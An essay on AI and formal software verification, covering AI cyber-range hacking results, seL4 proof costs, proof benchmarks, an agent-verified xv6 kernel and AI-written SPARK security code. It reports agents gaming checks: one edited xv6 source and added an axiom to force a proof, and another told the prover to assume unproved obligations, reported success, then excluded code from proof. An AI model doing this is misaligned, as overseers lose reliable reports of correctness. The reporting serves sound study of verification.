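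The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute's staff had not planted a way into the test network, and that they had analysed the likely threats to it and reviewed the security of its design. Both Astra models got in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

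Progress had been quick here too. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of a separate set of 226 challenges involving real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

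The institute's test favoured the models because their cybersecurity safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by advising that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The models found an unintended weakness in a system with many parts, and nobody told them where it was. This is stronger evidence for the general view than any puzzle score. Supporters can also add that AI has begun to write proofs about system software and that agents complete longer software tasks every year.

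### One success or no failures

Breaking into a system and keeping it safe may require much of the same knowledge, but they make very different demands on reliability. Suppose an attacker makes 60 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Now suppose a maintainer makes 300 changes to a system, each with a 99% chance of causing no serious failure. The chance of getting through all of them without one is:

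0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Although almost all of the attacker's attempts fail, at least one will probably succeed. The maintainer will probably cause a serious failure at some point, even though it gets almost every change right.

Real-world attempts are not independent, and a failed attack can alert the defenders. The AI Security Institute's ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so a failed attempt there sets an attacker back less than it would at a well-defended company. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so it was far more reliable than the attacker in the example. But a run counted as a success no matter how many dead ends the model met on the way. Twelve successes also don't rule out a high failure rate, since a model that failed one run in five would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

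Attackers also get better feedback than maintainers. They learn immediately whether they have gained access, and can try something else if they haven't. A maintainer who introduces a fault may not find out for years.

Defenders can use the attacker's advantage themselves by having a model attack their system first and fixing what it finds. This is a real benefit of general ability, but it helps less in deciding when the system is safe, because a search that finds nothing may have missed something. It also catches only failures that the model can recognise when it causes them. The loss of Ariane 5 involved no intruder, and its guidance unit shut down exactly as its specification required, so a model might not have recognised the shutdown as a failure.

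### What the common factor can predict

A company choosing a model for a large software project can reasonably start with the one with the best general scores. The common factor is good evidence that a much stronger model will usually do better, even on work no benchmark covers. It is less useful for choosing between close competitors. In Huang and colleagues' tests, for instance, the two best models on complete instructions were the two worst on incomplete ones.

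A general score can sometimes predict a success rate too. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch AI then fits a curve to the results of models already tested on it, which gives the expected score for a model with any given index value. To fit such a curve for flight software maintenance, somebody would first have to grade many models on that work. Even then, the curve would give only an average score, not whether the remaining failures were trivial or catastrophic.

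Epoch AI has also measured models against a fixed standard, the one it applies to its own employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard, not even the two at the top of the index. An employer's standard for research work is demanding, but still far below what a launcher's guidance system needs.

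## The view that large systems can be turned into checkable pieces

Many researchers in formal methods, the field that applies mathematical proof to software and hardware, think AI can help with large systems even if its skill at proving theorems doesn't carry over to them. In their approach, engineers would break a system into parts, write a specification for each part and for the whole, and have a machine check that the parts meet their specifications and fit together. The AI would then work on a long series of compact, checkable tasks.

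Leonardo de Moura (2026) argues for this approach in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. He created Lean and works at Amazon Web Services, which uses it, so he has a stake in the outcome. Like Kruer, he worries that AI writes code faster than people can review it. A proof covers every possible input, including those that nobody has tested.

De Moura thinks most bugs occur where components meet, because two components can each pass their own tests and still fail together. He writes that if each comes with a proof against a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction". He wants to use this approach to rebuild the software that other projects depend on, including cryptography, storage engines and compilers, so that those projects can inherit the proofs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a programme with a similar aim, which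 Ammann (2026) describes as using AI to increase the speed, scale and scope of formal verification.

### Two components and a tank

In a small invented example of the method, a pump filling a 200 cm deep tank must stop before the tank overflows. One team writes a gauge program that turns a sensor's count into a level, and another writes a controller that switches off the pump when the level is high. Each component has a contract with a precondition on its input and a guarantee about what the component does when the precondition holds.

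| Component | Precondition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge | The sensor count r is between 0 and 4,000 | Returns g = r/2, which is between 0 and 2,000 |
| Controller | The level x is between 0 and 200 | Switches the pump off whenever x ≥ 190 |

The gauge's output g becomes the controller's input x. Before anyone can rely on the controller's guarantee, they have to prove that g always meets its precondition:

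if 0 ≤ g ≤ 2,000, then 0 ≤ g ≤ 200.

This is false, because g is 1,500 when the tank is three-quarters full. The proof fails, and the teams discover that one was working in millimetres and the other in centimetres. Neither had written down the unit, and each component would have passed its own team's tests. The teams found this scattered assumption because the contracts stated ranges.

The ranges could easily have missed it. Suppose the gauge returned centimetres, from 0 to 200, while the controller expected millimetres, from 0 to 2,000, and stopped the pump at 1,900. Every output of the gauge would then be an acceptable input, so the contracts would fit. But the controller would never receive a number above 200, and the pump would never stop. To catch this mistake, the teams need a theorem about the whole system. If w is the true level in centimetres and the sensor gives 20 counts per centimetre,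 they can write:

if r = 20w and w ≥ 190, then the pump is off.

At w = 195, the count is 3,900 and the gauge returns 195, so the pump keeps running. The theorem is false, so a sound checker will reject any attempted proof.

Critics of de Moura's essay made the same point in a forum thread started by a user called regulator. One anonymous commenter objected that verified components often satisfy local properties while violating a global one. Another wondered whether de Moura's "shared specification" meant one specification for the whole system. If it does, his claim is correct, but somebody has to write the global requirement as well as the local contracts.

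Once the teams fix the units, the proof takes a few steps. If w is at least 190, then r is at least 3,800, the controller receives a level of at least 190 cm, and it stops the pump. But the theorem still assumes that the physical sensor satisfies r = 20w. Foam on the liquid or a badly mounted sensor could make that false, and the tank could then overflow even though the proof was valid. The engineers could allow for a sensor error of up to 5 cm, but the proof would then hold only if the controller stopped the pump at a reading of 185 cm. They would have to examine the sensor and the tank to learn whether 5 cm is enough, because a proof can't establish that.

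Real projects move assumptions into contracts in this way. The programming language Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" when the compiler can't check how it uses memory. Programmers usually record the conditions this code relies on only in comments. In a June talk, Lean's developers (2026) described a Google tool that lets programmers write these conditions as machine-checkable Lean specifications.

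### What it cost to verify seL4

The best-known historical measure of the effort involved is the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the kernel's C code meets its specification.

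The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, an executable specification that adds how it does it, and the C code itself. They proved that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the executable one allows. The C code therefore never departs from the abstract specification.

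| Work | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code | 2.2 person-years |
| Writing the abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | About 4 person-months |
| Proving that the code meets it | 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries | About 20 person-years |

The proof therefore had about 23 lines for every line of C and took about nine times as much work as the kernel. However, about 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar new kernel would need 6 person-years of proof, bringing the total for kernel and proof to 8. That is twice what a standard cost model predicted for writing the kernel with no assurance.

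Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor. One was a small version of the tank problem. The hardware returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, and most of the code checked for that value, but one place checked for NULL instead.

The pieces of seL4 were much less independent than the gauge and the controller. The proof divided along function boundaries, with preconditions and guarantees for each function, but the team also had to prove more than 150 invariants, facts that must remain true as the kernel runs. For example, if a permission to reply to a program exists anywhere in memory, that program must be waiting for a reply. A change in one function can break an invariant that another function relies on. In the first stage of the proof, which linked the two specifications,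 invariants took 80% of the effort.

This made it hard to guess from a change's size how much work it would take. The team added one system call in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. Adding a single-use permission to reply changed less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year because the change broke invariants throughout the kernel. Breaking a system into pieces saves the most work when each piece depends on few facts about the others, and the team had designed seL4 with that in mind.

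Klein and colleagues also published a list of what they had trusted without proof: the C compiler, the assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, cache management, and the hardware. They gave only an informal argument that the kernel always has a consistent view of its own memory. Klein, Andronick and colleagues' later *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* extended the proof to the compiled binary, so more work can shorten the list.

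### When the specification costs more than the software

Kruer also objects that a rigorous specification can take more work than the software, and that engineers often learn what the specification should be only while they are building the system. Some specifications stay fixed, such as the definition of the instructions that a family of processors must carry out. But Kruer argues that checking a whole processor directly against such a definition takes too many resources, so engineers need more detailed specifications that stop being valid whenever the design changes.

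Kruer's main evidence comes from chip design, where a mistake in a finished chip is expensive. Kruer writes that, anecdotally, a typical processor project has about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. Kruer also cites a 2022 survey by the Wilson Research Group. According to *Part 8*, a Siemens article on that survey, most parts of the industry had only about one verification engineer per design engineer, though 5 to 1 was "not unusual" for processors.

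Headcounts understate the effort spent on verification, because design engineers also spent 49% of their time on it. If verification engineers spent all their time on verification, a team with equal numbers of each would spend roughly three times as much effort on verification as on design (1.49 to 0.51). That is close to Kruer's anecdotal figure, though for a different reason.

These numbers show that checking a chip takes more work than designing it, which is not quite Kruer's claim. Verification engineers spent more time on debugging than on anything else, and the staffing figures don't separate the time spent writing specifications from other work. In seL4, the abstract specification took about 4 person-months, compared with more than two person-years for the kernel and about 20 person-years for the proof.

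The claim that specifications change is better supported. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification. About half of all the changes at that stage, including those to the executable specification, related to bugs in the algorithms or design. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, reported from the 2022 survey that engineers often cite changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications as a source of chip faults. So a first draft of a specification may be easy to produce, but engineers can't treat it as finished.

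The chip industry also shows that pieces which pass their checks can fail when combined. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents working on chips got a design right in its first manufactured version, down from 14.4% in 2024. In Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Siemens describes how a product can fail because of interactions nobody stated, even when every block is correct and every formal property passes. The survey can't show that such interactions caused the decline. But chip firms still struggle to write down what the whole system depends on, despite their long experience with formal specification.

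### Cheaper proofs and cheaper specifications

De Moura replies that AI changes how much work verification takes. In an interview, The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*, he recalls that verifying a program normally took about ten times as long as writing it, close to the seL4 figure. He says that developing the proofs by hand and repairing them after every change was harder than the specification. He now leaves such repairs to AI, and describes having it rewrite other people's proofs on subjects he didn't know. If this works on large systems, a change like the one that took the seL4 team a year would take much less time.

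Better models alone may not be enough. Lean's developers said in their June talk that proof assistants did not yet scale well at the basic step of turning code and its specification into a list of statements to prove. With Lean's standard tools, the time this step took grew faster than the length of the program. A new framework kept the time proportional to the program's length on a small test problem. The developers said that without this framework, verifying software as large as the messaging app Signal would be too slow.

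De Moura also suggests a shortcut, which is to use a slow, simple program as the specification for a fast, complicated one. For instance, a person could specify a sorting program by writing one that tries every possible order until it finds the right one. This program would be too slow to use in practice but easy to understand. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same answer.

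Sometimes a single property comes close to what people want. Kim Morrison, a colleague of de Moura's, had Claude translate the compression library zlib into Lean and prove that decompressing compressed data returns the original. That theorem fits in a few lines, but a "compressor" that left its input unchanged would satisfy it too. The translated library also had to pass zlib's existing tests, which such a compressor would fail. The first version of the theorem covered only inputs smaller than about a gigabyte, a limit Claude had chosen to make the proof work. The theorem stated this limit, but a user with larger files would still need to notice it.

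Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports that AI agents drafted both specifications and proofs for three real codebases with almost no human labour, and found bugs in a drone autopilot. This weakens Kruer's argument about cost, since the scarce experts would no longer have to write every line.

### Who judges the specification?

Somebody still has to decide whether the specification is the right one, because a proof checker can only verify code against the specification it is given. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that the usual automatic check on an AI-written specification finds syntax and type errors but doesn't establish that the specification matches what the user wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, concludes that only the user can determine whether it does, and calls validating specifications the central bottleneck.

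AI-written specifications can look thorough but mean very little. Another commenter in the forum thread described specifications that had fifty conditions, but whose theorems only repeated a definition. In the tank example, an agent might define "safe" as "the pump is off or the level is below 190 cm", and then prove that the system is not safe when the pump is on and the level is 190 cm or more. The theorem holds for any pump program, including one that never stops the pump.

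Lahiri suggests helping users through tests and simple questions. The tank's owner may not be able to read a theorem, but can say whether the pump should be running at 195 cm. Such questions can expose a wrong specification, but only if a person or an AI thinks to ask about the right case, and the owner might never be asked about foam.

People also have more to judge in large systems. With the Riemann proof, a person had only about twenty lines to read, because experts had already vetted the definitions. seL4's abstract specification was about a third as long as the C code when both were written in the same notation. It was simpler to reason about than the code, but much less compact than a famous theorem.

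Some programs have no settled specification. De Moura says in the interview that this is true of most of Lean, because users keep asking for different behaviour. Only its small proof kernel is simple and stable enough to specify fully. The same may be true of many large systems. Engineers would then have to choose a few critical parts or properties to prove and rely on other methods for the rest.

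De Moura acknowledges that specifying a medical device or a voting system involves values as well as logic, so engineers can't settle it alone. He suggests that AI could explain formal specifications in plain language to people who can't read them. That would help a tank operator who knows about the foam but doesn't know Lean, though the operator's approval would then depend on the explanation being accurate.

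## Can AI prove large software systems correct?

Breaking a large system into checkable pieces helps only if somebody can prove the pieces correct and combine the proofs. Software proofs are also the most direct test of whether success in mathematics carries over to software. The same proof kernel can check theorems about prime numbers and theorems about compilers, and it applies the same rules to both. But mathematicians mostly state theorems using the shared definitions in Mathlib, whereas software developers write their own definitions for each project and spread them across many files.

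In early 2026, the best general models failed to prove most of the theorems about software that researchers gave them. By autumn, two researchers had used AI agents to verify a complete operating-system kernel.

### 500 theorems from 23 projects

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects on subjects such as compilers, type systems and cryptographic protocols. People had already proved all the theorems. The researchers removed those proofs and asked the models to write new ones.

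On average, each theorem relied, directly or indirectly, on 37.9 definitions and lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove larger ones) from other files in its project. Problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, relied on none.

Each general model wrote eight candidate proofs and could use Lean's error messages to repair each failed one up to three times. In one condition, the researchers gave the model the material from other files that the original proof had used. In the other, they gave it the whole project, or as much of it as would fit, always including that material.

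| Model | Theorems proved with selected material | Theorems proved with the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model specialised for Lean proofs, does well on mathematics benchmarks. Xin and colleagues conclude from its low score that provers tuned for mathematics transfer poorly to software. But the model has only 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the other three, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not isolate the cause of the low score.

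Another specialist prover, Harmonic's Aristotle, which is known for olympiad-level mathematics, did much better, proving 69% of a separate set of 100 theorems. Gemini 3 Pro proved 65%. These tasks were easier than the main test because Aristotle needs a project that compiles, so the researchers left in the statements of earlier lemmas from the same file, including any that the original proof had used. When they removed those statements, as in the standard set-up, Gemini's score on the same theorems fell to 41%.

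Models also did worse when a theorem rested on a long chain of definitions and lemmas. When Gemini was given the whole project, the correlation between the length of the longest chain and its success was −0.36, or −0.21 after Xin and colleagues allowed for differences between projects. When Gemini was given selected material, they report success rates of 38.0%, 25.5% and 21.1% for short, medium and long chains. These rates can show only the direction of the trend, because all three are below Gemini's overall rate of 41.0%.

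These scores are out of date because all three companies have since released much stronger models. They are still useful for working out why the early models failed.

### What held the early models back

A model might fail to prove a software theorem because it lacks the relevant facts, is unfamiliar with the project's definitions, gets too few attempts, or is not capable enough. Each explanation leads to a different forecast. Better search tools would fix a lack of relevant facts, for example, but would do little for a model that is not capable enough.

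Missing facts explain only a small part of the early failures. Picking out the relevant material raised Gemini's score by about six percentage points, but it still failed on 59% of the theorems. The lemmas from the same file helped much more, adding 24 points on the smaller set. Those lemmas provide background information and also show how somebody had already divided a hard proof into steps.

Unfamiliar definitions caused more trouble. For about half the theorems that Gemini never proved, the first error was a name that did not exist in the project, even though the correct names were in the prompt. An agent that can search the project's files could easily avoid this mistake.

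Training on software proofs helps too. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (7 billion parameters) on about 200,000 explained proof steps from seL4, the verified kernel described earlier, leaving out the proofs of their test theorems. The model proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was GPT-4's 27.06%, but that was on a different set of 340 theorems, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of the improvement. The model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security-related projects outside seL4, so it had learned something more general than seL4's vocabulary.

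The number of attempts seems to matter less than what a model can do during each one. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave software lemmas to Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. Their main target was Iris, a library written in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) for proving properties of programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory.

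The researchers deleted the proof of each lemma in Iris's four core modules and blocked the agent's access to the internet and to old versions of the files. The agent could read everything else in the project. After each failed attempt, a checking program reported which line had failed and what the agent still had to prove, and the agent could retry up to 30 times. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas.

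VeriSoftBench allowed about as many tries, with up to 32 checks (eight proofs with up to three repairs each) compared with 31 for Kan and colleagues. Their agent also got 79.2% of the lemmas right on its first attempt. But it could open files and look up definitions as it worked, while the models in VeriSoftBench had only the prompt. The agent also spent more than five minutes per lemma on average.

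In 2025, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues reported in *VeruSAGE* that their best combination of model and agent completed over 80% of 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in Rust. The tasks used Verus, which passes many proof steps to an automatic solver, so the score is not directly comparable with the Lean results.

Better models probably also account for some of the improvement. Kan and colleagues ran the open model Kimi K2.6 with the same agent and checks as Opus 4.7 on 40 lemmas with short proofs. Both models proved all 40, but Kimi took about seven times as long. On lemmas whose proofs ran beyond about 50 lines, Kimi often failed even after 30 retries, while Opus wrote proofs of more than 200 lines. This comparison holds the set-up fixed, whereas the model, the tools and the theorems all changed between the 41% result on VeriSoftBench and the 100% result on Iris.

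The Iris result is impressive, but Opus may have seen Iris's proofs in training, since they have been public for years. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial cases, Opus's proofs differed from the originals. They also gave Opus 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and it proved all of them. Opus still had an advantage on these lemmas, because Rocq versions of the same modules already existed.

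The other advantage was that experts had already written every lemma's statement, which did part of the work by dividing the proofs into smaller steps. The Lean version of those modules has 72 lemmas, compared with 49 in Rocq. The agent proved 90.3% of the Lean lemmas on its first attempt, but only 75.5% of the larger Rocq ones.

### Finishing a whole project

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, left more of that work to the agents. They built 43 Lean projects from real software, including data structures, blockchain protocols and distributed systems. For each project, they set the data types, each function's input and output types, and the specifications, which totaled 2,705 across all projects. An agent had 90 minutes to write the functions and prove that they met every specification. In a second version, the researchers supplied the code and the agent wrote only the proofs.

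| Model and reasoning effort | Projects finished, writing code and proofs | Projects finished, writing proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extra high | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

GPT-5.5 finished 27 projects at one effort setting and 2 at another, with the same tools and time limit. A low score in a test like this can therefore reflect the effort setting as much as the model's ability. The time limit also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when their 90 minutes ran out, and had not started a proof for most of the specifications they left unproved.

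With extra-high effort, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 63% of the projects. The second figure would have been far lower if failures were spread at random. An average project had about 63 specifications, and the chance of proving all of them would be:

0.873⁶³ ≈ 0.02%

Failures clustered in certain projects, often in groups of specifications that depended on the same few missing invariants. Retrying each specification separately would not have helped much, because the agent first had to discover the invariants they shared.

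The agents could often invent and reuse lemmas. In the finished projects, lemmas the agents invented made up a median of about 70% of the proof text, and nearly every finished project reused at least one of them for several specifications. But long chains of lemmas were still hard. Ye and colleagues used one set of GPT-5.5's finished proofs to count the layers of lemmas each specification needed, then checked how the other runs did on the same specifications. When the agents wrote both code and proofs, those runs proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no extra lemmas, but 50.6% of those that needed four or more layers.

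Spreading a project over several files made little difference by itself. Within a project, specifications that referred to another module failed hardly more often than others, but those that used a definition supplied by the researchers failed 14.9 percentage points more often. Every agent could open every file, so it could find the facts even if it had trouble reasoning about them. In the Ariane 5 failure, by contrast, the problem was that the trajectory was missing.

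Letting agents write the code themselves sometimes made the proofs easier. In five cases, an agent swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler one and proved all 250 specifications involved. When the same agents had to use the original algorithms, they proved 201. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, and the specifications did not require speed. An agent that looks for the easiest program to verify will tend to sacrifice properties the specification leaves out, so the specification would have to include any requirement for speed.

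People had written or approved all of these specifications. The projects included hardly any concurrent software, in which several parts run at the same time, whereas an operating-system kernel contains a great deal of it.

### A kernel verified in 102 days

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching students. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they used Claude Code agents to verify its kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. That is slightly smaller than seL4. But xv6 runs on several processor cores at once and has a file system inside the kernel, whereas the verified seL4 kernel runs on a single core. Nobody had designed xv6 with verification in mind.

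The two MIT researchers proved their theorem about the compiled kernel rather than the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They used a detailed public model of RISC-V, a family of processors, and added their own models of shared memory, the disk, the serial port and power failures.

Their most striking result is a proof that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can only print "hello world" or one of a list of permitted error messages on the console. Similar guarantees cover commands that read and write files, search text or pass output from one program to another, even if the power fails and the machine restarts. To prove this, the researchers and their agents had to verify the shell and the other programs involved as well as the kernel.

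### How one theorem exposes mismatched parts

Each function in the kernel has its own specification, much like the contracts in the tank example. If function A calls function B, the theorem about A is conditional on B meeting its specification. A separate "link" file then replaces that condition with the proved theorem about B. If A needs something that B does not guarantee, Rocq rejects the link.

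The links continue upwards until they reach the first instruction the processor runs after power-on. The final theorem doesn't mention the functions' specifications. It describes only the hardware, the initial contents of memory and disk, and the behaviour visible from outside. An agent that writes a poor specification for one function therefore can't make the theorem false. Either the proof fails because the parts no longer fit together, or the specification was good enough to prove the theorem.

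In one example, the kernel wrote to the serial port in two ways, for its own messages and for output from users' programs. Both checked that the port had room before sending data, and the agents proved each correct separately. Each proof assumed that its own code controlled the port. The researchers could not combine the proofs into the final theorem, because only one piece of code could control the port. The conflict revealed a real bug, since the two could write at the same time and overflow the port's buffer. The researchers fixed it by making both use the same lock.

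Another bug involved an assumption about the hardware. When a program uses a page of memory, the processor either records this itself or interrupts the kernel so that the kernel can record it. Under the RISC-V specification, processors start in the mode that interrupts the kernel, but developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator that starts in the other mode. The kernel had no code to handle the interrupts. The proof exposed the bug because it used a model that follows the specification.

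Machine-checked proof found both bugs, which came from scattered assumptions like those that destroyed Ariane 5. In all, the project found 11 bugs in xv6, one in the processor model, and one in the tool that translates that model into Lean. The method works when the proof covers both the code that makes an assumption and the part of the system the assumption is about. It would have missed the second bug if the researchers had used a processor model that copied the emulator.

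### What people supplied

Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that they planned the overall proof themselves, decided what the final theorem should say, and were heavily involved in designing the layers between the hardware and the user's programs. They found agents good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but "not at all good" at inventing useful abstractions.

With the file system, for example, the agents first described every operation in terms of individual blocks of data on the disk. Their specifications became so long and fragile that they could not finish the proofs. The researchers then made them describe the system in terms of files and directories, which simplified the specifications enough for the agents to finish.

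Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. Usually the researchers had not understood the problem well enough themselves, and they learned from the failed attempt how to set a better goal. Three parts of the project took three tries each. Agents could also improve a design. In one case, an agent had been stuck on a proof for two days. Two other agents reviewed its plan and exchanged about ten rounds of comments with it over a few hours, and it then finished the proof in about two hours.

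Agents also tried to get around difficulties. One agent could not prove that a newly created file was safe from interference by other programs. On one attempt it changed xv6's source code to make the proof work, and on another it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The researchers caught the first change because agents could not alter the official copy of xv6, and the second because an automatic report lists every axiom behind the final theorem. The original proof had failed because the kernel had a bug, which the agent had not noticed.

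The most worrying mistake got past all of these checks for a time. Towards the end, the researchers asked an agent to file away the documents for completed parts of the project, expecting every part to be complete. The agent replied that crash safety was unfinished. The crash-safety theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about whether a user's files would survive a power cut. A design document recorded the problem, but in a long list of technical details that nobody had read in full. The researchers later fixed the theorem.

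The links between functions could not have revealed this error, because all the parts agreed. The mistake was in the statement they were proving.

### What it cost and what it assumes

The work took 102 days from the first idea. Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers and the researchers' own time. The researchers wrote 6,058 prompts in the sessions whose records survive, about 91% of the total. Half the prompts had 13 words or fewer, such as an instruction to finish one function's proof. They usually used the longer ones to settle design questions.

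The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, while two people working for 102 days comes to well under one. That is a very large difference in labour, even allowing for the fact that the projects proved different things and that Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on Iris and the public processor model, neither of which existed when the seL4 team began. They had also worked on verified file systems for more than a decade, so a team without that experience might need much longer.

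The agents seem to have replaced human effort partly by writing more code. They wrote almost 1.3 million lines of Rocq, or about 190 for each line of kernel source, compared with about 23 for seL4. Some of the agents' code concerns the processor or the users' programs, however. The extra length slows down checking. The researchers later had an agent translate everything into Lean, which made it about half as long. The translation needed some supervision, but far less than the original work.

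Agents also made the proof much easier to keep up to date. Any change to xv6 can move code to new addresses, which breaks proofs throughout the project. The researchers updated to a new version 26 times. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. This supports de Moura's claim that AI can take over proof repair, but most of these changes were mechanical. Strengthening a specification or invariant remained slow because it meant changing many files. The seL4 change that took a person-year was of this harder kind, so the 35-minute median is a poor guide to how long it would take today.

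The project also doesn't show how the human work would grow with the size of the system. The AI-written C compiler discussed earlier has 186,000 lines, 28 times as many as xv6. If a system that size needed 28 times as many design decisions, people would again become the bottleneck, even if the proofs took almost no effort. But a large system may reuse a few designs many times, in which case the human work would grow more slowly.

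The final theorem restricts what the system may print but does not guarantee that it will print anything, so a kernel that froze at start-up would satisfy it. (Running xv6 shows that it does respond.) The theorem also does not show that one program's data stays hidden from another. It depends on Rocq's proof kernel, the script that converts the compiled kernel into a form Rocq can read, and the accuracy of the processor, memory and device models.

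To check what the console theorem means, a person would have to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines for the processor model. Specialists maintain the processor model for many other uses, and the definitions and model together are tiny compared with the proof, but they are far more than a person had to read for the Riemann hypothesis.

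## What a machine-checked proof of software leaves unchecked

A proof about software holds only if everything in its trusted base is right. In the tank example, the teams proved that the pump stops when the water reaches 190 cm, but an error in any layer of the trusted base could still make the tank overflow:

| Layer | How the tank could overflow despite the proof |
|---|---|
| Specification | The theorem covers one pump, but two pumps fill the tank |
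| Model of the environment | Foam makes the sensor report too low a level |
| Unverified code at the edges | The code that reads the sensor sometimes passes on an old reading |
| Compiler and runtime | The compiler turns a correct program into faulty machine code |
| Checker | A bug in the proof assistant lets it accept a false theorem |

The runtime is code that a programming language adds to every program for jobs such as managing memory. Researchers have found errors in all five layers, and better AI will help with some much more than others.

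### Specifications that leave something out

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 78,000 lines of security software, nearly all written by AI agents. The software includes encryption methods, secure connections and a chat client, and is mostly written in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. A tool called GNATprove generated 49,280 proof obligations, statements that must be true if the code meets its specification, and all were eventually proved. For one encryption method, about six hours of supervision replaced roughly six weeks of a junior developer's time.

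For the secure connections and the newer encryption methods, the agents proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as a numeric overflow or a read outside an array. They proved correct output for only some components, such as the hash functions.

One mistake was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer securely. After the two computers agree on a shared secret K, each makes its encryption keys by hashing K together with other values. The standard requires:

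key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session ID)

Here ‖ means joining values end to end, H is a hash of the opening exchange, and X is a label for the key. The agent put X before H. The result was still a well-formed key and caused no run-time error, so the code met every proof obligation. The opening handshake also worked, because it depends on H but not on the finished keys. But the first encrypted packet failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used program written independently. If the agent's program had connected only to a copy of itself, both ends would have made the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

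FrodoKEM, an encryption method intended to resist attacks by quantum computers, comes in several sizes called parameter sets. The agent's encoder packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest set but wrong for the larger ones. The code met all its proof obligations and passed the official tests for the smallest set. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct answers, exposed the error when run on the larger sets.

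The agents had proved only that FrodoKEM has no run-time errors and had never stated what the encoder should output. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it looks more like a missing specification. The distinction matters because careful review may find a wrong formula, but a reviewer who reads only the existing statements may not notice a missing one.

On another encryption method, ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it added an instruction telling the prover to assume them and then reported success. After human review caught this, Philipp changed the agent's instructions to forbid it, but the agent later excluded many parts of the code from proof instead. An automatic ban on exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the code for network connections, has to be excluded. A tool can list every assumption and exclusion, but somebody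 still has to judge which ones are legitimate.

Philipp's specifications also left out timing. A program that computes the right answer can still leak a secret through its running time, so Philipp added separate timing tests that the agents had to pass.

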